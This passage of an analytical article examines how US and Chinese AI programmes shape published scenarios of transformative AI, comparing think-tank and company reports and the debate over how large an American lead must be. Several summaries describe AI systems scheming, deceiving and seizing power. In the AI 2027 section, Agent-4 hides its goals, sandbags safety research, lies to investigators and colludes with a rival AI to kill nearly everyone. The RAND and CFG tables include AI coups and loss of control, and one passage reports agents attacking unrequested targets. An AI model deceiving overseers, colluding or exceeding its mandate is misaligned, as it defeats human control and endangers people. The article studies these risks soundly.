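# How national AI programmes shape scenarios of transformative AI

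## National AI programmes and how scenarios are built from them

A national AI programme is the mix of state plans, money, chips, energy, firms and researchers through which a country develops artificial intelligence. It need not be a single project with a director and a budget, and neither the United States nor China, the two leading countries, runs its programme that way. For several years, think tanks and governments have written scenarios and built models of what would happen if one or more of these programmes produced AI powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states. Their conclusions differ a good deal, but some of the disagreement arises because they use terms differently and do different kinds of work.

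### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar comparison in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares his definition with three others and finds all four ambiguous, because it is unclear what would count as a change on that scale. The term does describe effects, though, so it could apply to a system that doesn't much resemble a human mind, but not to a brilliant system that nobody used.

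Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions differ on how much work that includes. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires human-level performance only on "a wide variety of tasks". *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, requires it on any intellectual task that humans can perform. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* also uses the term for superhuman systems. Two analysts who disagree about whether AGI would make a country dominant may therefore have different systems in mind.

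Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held with the Canadian government in March 2025, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. Whoever owns one human-level system can run many copies of it at once, around the clock and at faster than human speed. If those copies do most of the work of improving AI, the result could be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress that feeds on itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota find this convincing enough to leave AGI out of their selected scenarios and go straight to superintelligence. That seems hasty, because the copies would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

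The frontier is the most capable models existing at a given time. Reaching it requires compute, which is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Analysts measure a training run's compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The best chips depend on American designs, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. This narrow supply chain makes export controls effective. These controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or access to them abroad.

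A country can also get close to the frontier by using models developed elsewhere. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and may require only ordinary customer access to the stronger model. Another is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that fix a model's behaviour, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they capture what it has learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because most developers keep back their training data and methods. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication cannot be undone. A country that publishes weights also makes them available to its rivals. Downloading them gives a country a capable model, but not the ability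 to build the next one.

### What goes into a programme

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the Chinese programme as a series of layers, with energy at the bottom. Planners place wind and solar bases, nuclear stations and upgraded coal plants together with clusters of data centres, and Yu puts China's energy capacity at twice that of the United States. The next layer is compute. A national project begun in 2022, "East Data, West Computing", moves data centres to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap. In the chip layer, procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked buyers guarantee Huawei and other domestic makers a minimum level of demand, although imported chips still dominate the top end. The state also plans the supply of researchers through university quotas and AI lessons in schools, and provinces and cities compete for talent and industry.

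Private and state firms in China also compete. The official slogan is that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. In practice, "state direction" mostly means that the state picks the sectors, steers the inputs and sets the limits, while firms write the models. In the United States, companies supply most of the inputs as well. *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND study (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023), describes private corporations directing almost all investment in AI research, technical talent flowing to Silicon Valley, and a government that hopes to buy the results. The two systems differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate, since the US government controls who may buy the chips and Chinese firms compete for customers. The study treats full nationalisation in the United States, on the lines of the Manhattan Project, as a separate scenario. Later authors have mostly done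 the same, making a state takeover an event within the scenario rather than its starting point.

In December 2026 the United States leads in AI. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. China is second, months behind, and its firms make the best open-weight models. Whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first is disputed.

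### Scenarios, forecasts and formal models

A scenario is a story that follows from stated assumptions. It explores what would happen if those assumptions held, whether or not they are the most likely ones. The foreword to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* calls scenarios tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policy, and "not predictions". A good scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, and it can expose a plan that fails under conditions nobody had considered. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) uses scenarios this way. Players face a crisis on the road to AGI and have to work out what it means, with someone acting as National Security Advisor. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of such simulations. A scenario cannot show how probable it is, and added detail is misleading because it makes the story more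 vivid but less likely.

A forecast gives a probability or a date, and events can prove it wrong. For example, RE-Bench tests whether AI can do machine-learning research, with 0 marking the starting solution and 1 a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on the prediction site Metaculus was 1.21. Such a forecast does not explain why progress should go that way or what a government should do about it, and forecasters have little track record to go on for unprecedented events. A low probability also does not settle whether to prepare. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a five percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

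A formal model uses equations instead of a story, so an analyst can change one input and see how the result changes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. Root then adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Root's games are richer, but a simple version of the logic is that a state gains G by racing, while racing adds a probability r of a disaster that does it harm D. Racing is worthwhile while G > rD, so if the disaster becomes likely or harmful enough, restraint becomes the better choice. The model shows exactly which assumption the conclusion depends on, but it cannot show what values leaders in Washington and Beijing actually put on G, r and D, which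 is what most of the real argument is about.

### How one set of scenarios came about

In *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios and place them on two axes. One axis runs from gradual to fast progress, and the other from development spread over many competing actors to development dominated by one. They acknowledge that the axes are not precisely defined and that the placement is approximate.

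The axes are a guide for readers, and building the scenarios was more laborious. The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. The questions include whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, whether the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP are public, and whether both governments have launched projects worth over $10 billion to outpace each other. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the drafts with 20 outside experts, none of them directly affiliated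 with industry.

The team ruled out worlds with an arms race in which AI does not speed up AI research, reasoning that governments would then be unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority. This removed 128 of the 512 worlds, including the one in which two governments race because they wrongly believe a breakthrough is near. The team also dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, which it says are not unlikely, only less useful for policy. The number of bad endings in the final set therefore does not show how likely a bad ending is. The team considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it.

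Other sets of scenarios reflect different choices. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, built four scenarios from a two-by-two matrix of safety and access. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition (many developers, two, or one) into 30 cases, then chose five, deliberately favouring extreme and neglected ones.

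The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the study, splits each of its five scenarios into two endings.

| Scenario | Main assumption | United States and China | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | More compute stops buying much more ability | Talk of an arms race fades | *A bright winter*: investors flee, cheap and useful tools remain | *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers exploit open-weight agents |
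| Big AI | Agents are capable but need oversight; a few firms dominate | Chip controls leave China over a year behind by early 2027 | *The agent economy*: growth, with European open models as an alternative | *Silicon blackmail*: American firms threaten to leave Europe |
| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own improvement; a runaway system frightens governments | Both restrict the release of stronger models | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty licenses a few firms | *Unstable pause*: safety work lags and rivalry returns |
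| Arms race | AI is a military asset and nobody can verify a rival's work | Secret state-backed projects on both sides | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in an audited truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | An American firm leads, a Chinese one follows with open weights | *The cognitive revolution*: abundance under AI management | *Loss of control*: AI systems seize power |

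The Arms race scenario shows most clearly how the parts of a national programme drive a plot. In 2026 the American president brings the three leading laboratories into a secret partnership. China merges its AI companies into a consortium with the government, stops publishing weights and switches its main chipmaker to AI chips. It still has too few chips, so in 2027 it steals the weights of American models and briefly catches up. But it cannot run the stolen models efficiently on its own hardware, and it falls behind again. In July 2028 the Chinese president proposes a pause on military AI. The United States refuses because it could not verify that China was complying. The scenario splits into two endings a month later, when China either lands troops on Taiwan or blockades the island.

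Nearly everything in this scenario depends on the assumption that Chinese chipmaking does not catch up. If it did, there would be less reason to steal or panic. The split between the two endings has little to do with technology, since both start from the same AI and the same two national programmes.

The Centre for Future Generations also quantified its scenarios. It starts from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its figure for the largest training run of 2024, and has it grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in the Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. This difference alone would make the Take-off runs about five times as large as the Plateau runs after five years, and the Centre widens the gap by having growth slow faster in the Plateau. The team picked the rates to fit the scenarios, so the resulting curves are not forecasts and cannot count as evidence for the scenarios.

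The team stopped taking in new material in April 2025, and events since then have tested a few of its assumptions. Its Plateau scenario has progress flattening out by late 2026, which has not happened. Its Big AI scenario has Chinese firms more than a year behind by early 2027, but in December 2026 the gap is a matter of months. Take-off came closest on who leads and how, with closed American models in front and open Chinese ones shortly behind, though this is little evidence for its later chapters.

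### Decisive strategic advantage

Decisive strategic advantage, one of the discarded factors, matters more to the wider debate than most of the nine that the Centre for Future Generations kept. It means a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. The Centre set a demanding test for it, requiring AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by greatly improving missile defence or shutting down military sites through hacking. This test is sensible because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can still refuse orders. The Centre gave the advantage no separate question because it treated it as a probable result of superintelligence.

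CNAS disputes the related assumption that AGI turns into power by itself. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might sometimes fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is dangerous for the United States. That expectation can do harm even if it is wrong. In the Arms race scenario, for example, China moves on Taiwan while superhuman AI is still only a projection.

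## The view that the first country to build it sets the terms

Many people who build American AI, and some who make policy for it, expect it to bring the kind of advantage that Frelinger and Mueller warn against racing for, and think it would be worse to let China have it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said since 2024 that either the United States and its allies build AI and spread the benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

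### Why being first might matter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the view most boldly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Dictators with superintelligence could conquer the world and control their own people completely. Aschenbrenner adds that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because closely matched rivals would drop their precautions for fear of each other.

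The fullest recent case for this view is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument because the measures it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology firms have used the contest with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

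Anthropic's argument starts with repression. Rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how repressive they could be. AI might remove that limit, and an autocratic government that led in AI could sell its tools of repression to other autocrats.

The military argument depends on how soon a government could use a new model it controls, and Anthropic expects this to happen within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and link them into a working attack. Anthropic released it only to selected partners, in April 2026. With access to it, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because even a short lead would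 let one side repair or exploit flaws before the other knows they exist.

The blogger Noah Smith takes the hacking example further in *America is still beating China in the AI race* (Noahpinion, 2026). Nuclear weapons deter because both sides can use them, but Smith argues that a country with much better models could erase the savings in its rival's banks, and the rival could neither hack back nor plausibly respond with missiles. If he is right, a lead could matter a great deal without meeting the Centre for Future Generations' test for decisive strategic advantage, which requires AI that undermines nuclear deterrence. However, the argument only works if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, and the Firefox figures, if anything, suggest the opposite.

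Anthropic also expects the political system that produces the best AI to shape the rules for everyone else, and it fears that close competition would push companies to release models before testing them properly. It considers safety practices weaker at Chinese laboratories than at American ones. But it dislikes the word "race" because it sees a continuing contest for advantage, with no point at which one side has won for good. That view is easier to defend than the claim that everything depends on which country builds transformative AI first.

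### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models. Domestic adoption is about which countries make the best use of AI in business and government, and global distribution is about whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world runs on. Resilience, which Anthropic calls important but leaves aside, is the ability to stay politically stable while AI disrupts the economy. Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects better models to increase both adoption and sales. It concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

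In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios, the United States has tightened its export controls and Chinese chipmakers are still years behind. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a breakthrough American model from 2028. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI firms compete for foreign customers only in a few autocracies. Security teams in democracies use better models to fix the vulnerabilities that Chinese hackers rely on. The American lead attracts allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that writes the rules, so in Anthropic's account the lead reinforces itself. China then has good reason to bargain over AI and trade.

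In the second world, Washington has loosened its controls or left the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing gets them into the economy and the armed forces faster than the United States does. Chinese military hackers reach critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer markets, offering cheap, second-tier models. The data centres use older chips, which China can spare for export because its own firms use American chips bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad.

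In this second world, an American company still builds the technology first, although Anthropic's introduction to the paper refers to China overtaking America. So on Anthropic's account, being first lets a country set the terms only if its lead is long. The American lead in this world is a few months, which is roughly what it was when Anthropic wrote and what it is in December 2026. The bad world is easier to believe because it mostly carries the present gap forward to 2028, with much stronger models on both sides, while the good world requires the gap to double or triple.

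Three sets of policies are supposed to decide between these worlds:

- Washington would spend more on stopping chip smuggling, restrict sales of chipmaking tools further, and close off foreign data centres. Chinese firms were renting advanced American chips there, which export law did not prevent when Anthropic wrote, because it covered sales and not remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate had not passed the bill.
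- Congress would make it clear that large-scale distillation without permission is illegal, and American laboratories would share what they know about it with each other and with the government.
- The government would promote American chips and models abroad.

The case for the chip measures depends on a large gap in compute, about elevenfold if controls tighten, according to one estimate Anthropic cites. All three sets of policies address intelligence or global distribution. Anthropic says democracies should adopt AI faster, but it proposes nothing specific to speed up adoption at home and nothing at all for resilience. The omission on adoption is strange, because fast Chinese adoption causes so much of the harm in Anthropic's bad scenario. The United States could carry out every policy on the list and still be slow to use its models.

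### Who gains, and from what

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) consider more possibilities in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report RAND announced in July 2025. They interviewed 26 people, mainly AI experts, and wrote eight scenarios, which they chose for their impact rather than their likelihood. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and in whom it empowers.

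| Who gains power | Several developers in a close race | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and keep chips and data from their rivals | *The New '90s*: Washington controls AGI and decides who may use it |
| Its adversaries | *Cold War 2*: China draws level | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits China's system better |
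| Neither | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and states struggle against everyone else who has it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems built in haste by a few companies collude and take control |
| Nobody, because development stops or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears permanent decline and risks war to prevent it |

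The New '90s comes closest to the view that the first builder sets the terms. American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. The AGI turns out to be much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control and decides to limit its spread. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. Pavel and colleagues don't settle on one cause for the delay. Chip controls might work, American laboratories might prevent theft, or foreign researchers might fail to find a method that needs fewer chips. In the meantime, American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which strengthens the economy and the armed forces.

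Washington's power in The New '90s comes from withholding AGI, whereas in Anthropic's good scenario it comes from selling American AI to nearly everyone, which also improves security because defenders have it too. The United States sets the terms in both scenarios, but they call for opposite policies on who may use the best models. The New '90s also assumes that the United States depends far less on other countries than it does now, which is a strong assumption while Taiwanese factories make the best chips.

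In Authoritarian Advantage, China comes out ahead of the United States, but Pavel and colleagues do not say that it builds AGI first. China leads in using AI commercially and spreading it through society. Its surveillance systems identify dissidents almost without error, and robots replace low-skilled workers. Beijing gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute. The United States suffers from disinformation, unemployment and unrest. It adopts protectionist policies to escape its dependence on Chinese factories, and these policies slow its growth and strain its alliances.

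Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could also solve an old problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear. An AI adviser would be loyal and presumably truthful. This seems too optimistic, since a government that punishes people for unwelcome facts may well train its AI to leave those facts out. The American unrest in the scenario is more worrying because it is a failure of resilience, the front that Anthropic mentions but does not discuss further.

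In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. The United States and China try to keep chips and research from each other, but both build roughly equivalent systems. They put AI into drones, submarines and cyberweapons while the disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea continue, so an error by an automated system could start a war. Each tries to lock other countries into its own technology, and neither trusts the other enough to coordinate on safety. Pavel and colleagues think unofficial talks between experts might reduce the danger.

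They class Cold War 2 as a gain for America's adversaries even though the two countries end up level, because they measure each country against its position before AGI, when the United States was ahead. Anthropic applies the same rule when it treats "neck and neck" as its bad scenario. Parity is a loss from Washington's point of view, but a government elsewhere might prefer it to The New '90s, in which one country decides who gets AGI.

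Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, written for OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations team, looks only two years ahead and does not depend on AGI. Its two drivers are compute capacity and the adoption and diffusion of AI. In *America's AI Century*, the United States does well on both after clearing the bottlenecks that delay its data centres. In *Global AI with Chinese Characteristics*, China leads on both, helped by technical breakthroughs, relief from export controls and an American economic slowdown.

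The two mixed futures are more relevant to whether the first builder sets the terms. In *China's AI+ World* the United States keeps adding compute, but China wins a growing share of the world's users with cheaper models that it adapts to customers' needs. In *The US Standard* American data-centre building slows and China gains compute, yet American companies dominate the world market because customers trust them and their government has more allies. Adoption determines which country leads in both futures, so Brannen recommends watching market share abroad and adoption at home as well as Chinese progress on compute.

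Pavel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own work. Their scenario of a democratic coalition assumes that technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage, but they say this is unclear because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefit.

### What China would do

Anthropic's two scenarios differ mainly in what the United States decides to do. In both, China behaves in much the same way, spending heavily on chips, pushing adoption and getting hold of American technology where it can. This makes some sense, since the paper is addressed to American policymakers and varies what they can change. Anthropic also considers whether controls might spur China to build a better chip industry of its own, and finds little evidence for this. But it hardly discusses what Beijing would do if it were two years behind and falling further back. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race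 to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but still thinks this question needs an answer.

RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing starts from nearly the same facts as Anthropic's good world, with chip controls that work and a growing American lead. In its scenario, China's leaders conclude that their decline will soon be permanent, and they may move against Taiwan before it is too late. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American sanctions, although they note that China's nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy might restrain it. Anthropic expects the same lead to deter aggression. Both could be right, because a lead may deter aggression once everyone accepts it as settled, but while it is still growing, as it is in Anthropic's good world, it gives the country that is behind a reason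 to act early.

Measuring a lead in months also assumes that both countries are developing AI in the same direction. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who studies Chinese technology policy, questions this in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have ‘leads’ in AI?* (2026). He defines the American lead as the set of tasks that a skilled user can do with an American model and not with a Chinese one. By the same definition, China also has a lead, which includes any task that needs a strong model running on the user's own machines without the developer's permission. This is a good point about global distribution, where openness wins customers, but it matters less for hacking, where the advantage probably goes to whoever has the stronger model, open or not.

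Anthropic also claims that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States is far ahead. Smith agrees, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party is more likely to cooperate with a rival that is comfortably in front. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues instead that a truce makes more sense when the contest is closer, because if both powers get transformative AI at about the same time, neither has to fear a sudden shift in the balance of power.

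Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. When Amodei called for slower progress, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit". Discussing the reaction in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. If so, holding China back to lengthen the American lead could make talks harder. But the two governments had just agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, at a time when American models were ahead.

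### How large a lead is enough

In January 2026 Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that American companies could not slow down, because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also wanted a slower pace and said slowing down would take some coordination, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

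By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to do much more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the danger if they took an extra year or two to make models safer before those models reach critical levels of capability.

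Companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects overtake them. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room". Kumari reports that he thinks tighter limits on chips and chipmaking tools, together with better protection against theft, could widen the lead over the next three to five years. On this argument, export controls give companies time to be cautious, so wanting to stay ahead does not conflict with wanting to slow down.

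Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, objected in December 2026 that nobody says how large the lead has to be. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should first get further ahead and would then feel more comfortable about slowing down. When Qian asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". It is hard to see why that reasoning would stop applying if the lead grew to seventeen months.

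Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models have stayed months behind for the past year, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up. They point to its electricity, engineers or open models, and mistake stated ambitions for achievements. A longer lead in capabilities would not calm this fear, because the fear does not come from capabilities.

Amodei's figures allow a rough answer. If democracies want to slow down by T months and still be M months ahead afterwards, they need a lead of T + M months, assuming China keeps up its speed. Amodei's year or two makes T between 12 and 24 months, which is the whole lead in Anthropic's good world. Using all of it would leave the two countries level, the outcome that Anthropic wants to avoid. A 24-month lead would allow one year of slower progress and leave a one-year lead, while the present lead would allow very little slowing.

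Nobody specifies how long a lead the first country would need, and the answer depends on what the lead is for. A few months might be enough to repair software before a rival's model finds the same flaws, but writing the world's rules for AI would presumably take years.

If American companies slowed down, however, Chinese companies might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. Following includes distillation, copying methods that have already worked, and buying training data once it gets cheaper. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly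 change.

Models inside the laboratories would keep improving if only their release were held back, so Amodei does not count that as pacing. Limits on compute or automated research would slow those models too, and ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) expects less harm to the lead. It estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years of progress and considers the cost of safety rules too small to matter by comparison.

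ChinaTalk's estimate of how many months Chinese firms gain by following American ones relies on scarce evidence about distillation, so the exact number is unreliable. If it is roughly right, the United States has more room to slow down than the present gap suggests. But Anthropic cannot count those months both as a longer lead and as extra room to slow down. Stopping Chinese firms from following would lengthen the lead to perhaps 13 months, but their progress would then no longer depend on America's, so each month of slowing down would shorten the lead by a full month.

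So far, the size of the lead has not determined even Amodei's position on slowing AI development. In January, when American models were months ahead, he said that companies could not slow down. Over the following months he became more afraid of the technology. In November, when the lead was still only months, he proposed a law that would limit the speed of AI development and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the proposed law's principles voluntarily.

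## The view that a contest between states ends badly whoever leads

Anthropic and Amodei worry mainly about the length of the American lead. Other analysts think the contest itself is the danger, and that a comfortable lead for either country would not remove it. Scholars since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth between states as a cause of war, because it shifts power from one to the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this idea to AI, where an intelligence explosion could make the shift very fast. Even the possibility of such a shift might start an arms race through a security dilemma, in which each government builds AI to protect itself and so frightens the other into building more. The paper adds a danger less familiar to policymakers, that people lose control of AI altogether during the race, in which case it would not matter who had been ahead.

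### The Chinese programme in AI 2027

The best-known story of such a race is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The team wrote it one period at a time, asking each time what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team aimed to predict accurately, whereas the Centre for Future Generations chose scenarios that would be useful to policymakers. The team first finished an ending in which the race continues, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point.

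The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Chinese laboratories get little help from the state until mid-2026 because the country's leader prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older chips bought abroad and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

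Hawks in the Communist Party then persuade the General Secretary that China can no longer ignore the race. The government nationalises AI research, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they share methods, data and compute. The state builds a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and guarded housing and offices, and sends more than 80 percent of new chips there. In reality, neither China nor the United States has a single state project like this.

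Centralisation makes better use of China's chips but doesn't give it more of them. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen to 10 percent, while American companies hold 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent. The zone holds about 60 percent of China's compute, or about 6 percent of the world's, which is less than a third of what OpenBrain has.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, China makes up some of the difference by theft. Its intelligence agencies expect only one chance to steal a model's weights, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They therefore wait for a better model than the current one, Agent-1, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's administrator rights to get into 25 servers, each of which sends out 4 percent of a file of about 2.5 terabytes, and they finish in less than two hours.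 The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but they do little damage because the zone has already cut its outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

The stolen model brings DeepCent close to OpenBrain but not level with it, much as in the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario, because China lacks the chips to make full use of the model. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. In *AI 2027*, AI help makes algorithms improve 10 times as fast at DeepCent, and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain, as they would without it. At OpenBrain's speed, two months are worth about four years of research without AI help. Most of what goes wrong later in the story happens because the gap is short enough that a pause could hand China the lead, yet covers so much progress that both governments expect it to decide a war.

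### Two endings, one gap

In September 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Training has left Agent-4 with goals that differ from the ones OpenBrain wrote down, and it is working to make its successor serve its own goals. The safety team finds signs of this. For instance, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to it, which suggests that it had been holding back. The team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using the model.

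The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the result.

If the committee carries on, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both American-backed regime change and AI itself, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. In September the Americans could not stop because China was close, but now OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the Americans carry on. This is Qian's puzzle about how far ahead is far ahead, and the scenario suggests that no lead, small or large, would have led them to stop.

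During 2028 the AI systems on each side persuade the generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two governments make peace and agree to replace both systems with a joint successor that the systems themselves proposed and designed. The successor is supposed to serve both countries, but the real bargain is between the two AI systems. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, although the United States has led throughout.

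If the committee slows down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies separately, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. With DeepCent catching up, the president invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He uses it to close the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times China's share.

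The United States can be cautious in this ending because it has spare chips at home, and it doesn't need an agreement with China at that stage. Slowing down also seems to set OpenBrain back less than its managers feared. Safer-1's speed-up is still twice what DeepCent had in August, although DeepCent has presumably got faster since then.

Humanity survives and a federal world government eventually forms, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't present this as a simple happy ending. A small committee of chief executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world. A note compares the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", people who decide what all later generations will value. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. China's closeness in the race contributes to both, since it first discourages OpenBrain from stopping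 and then gives the president a reason to merge the American companies.

### What happened to the dates

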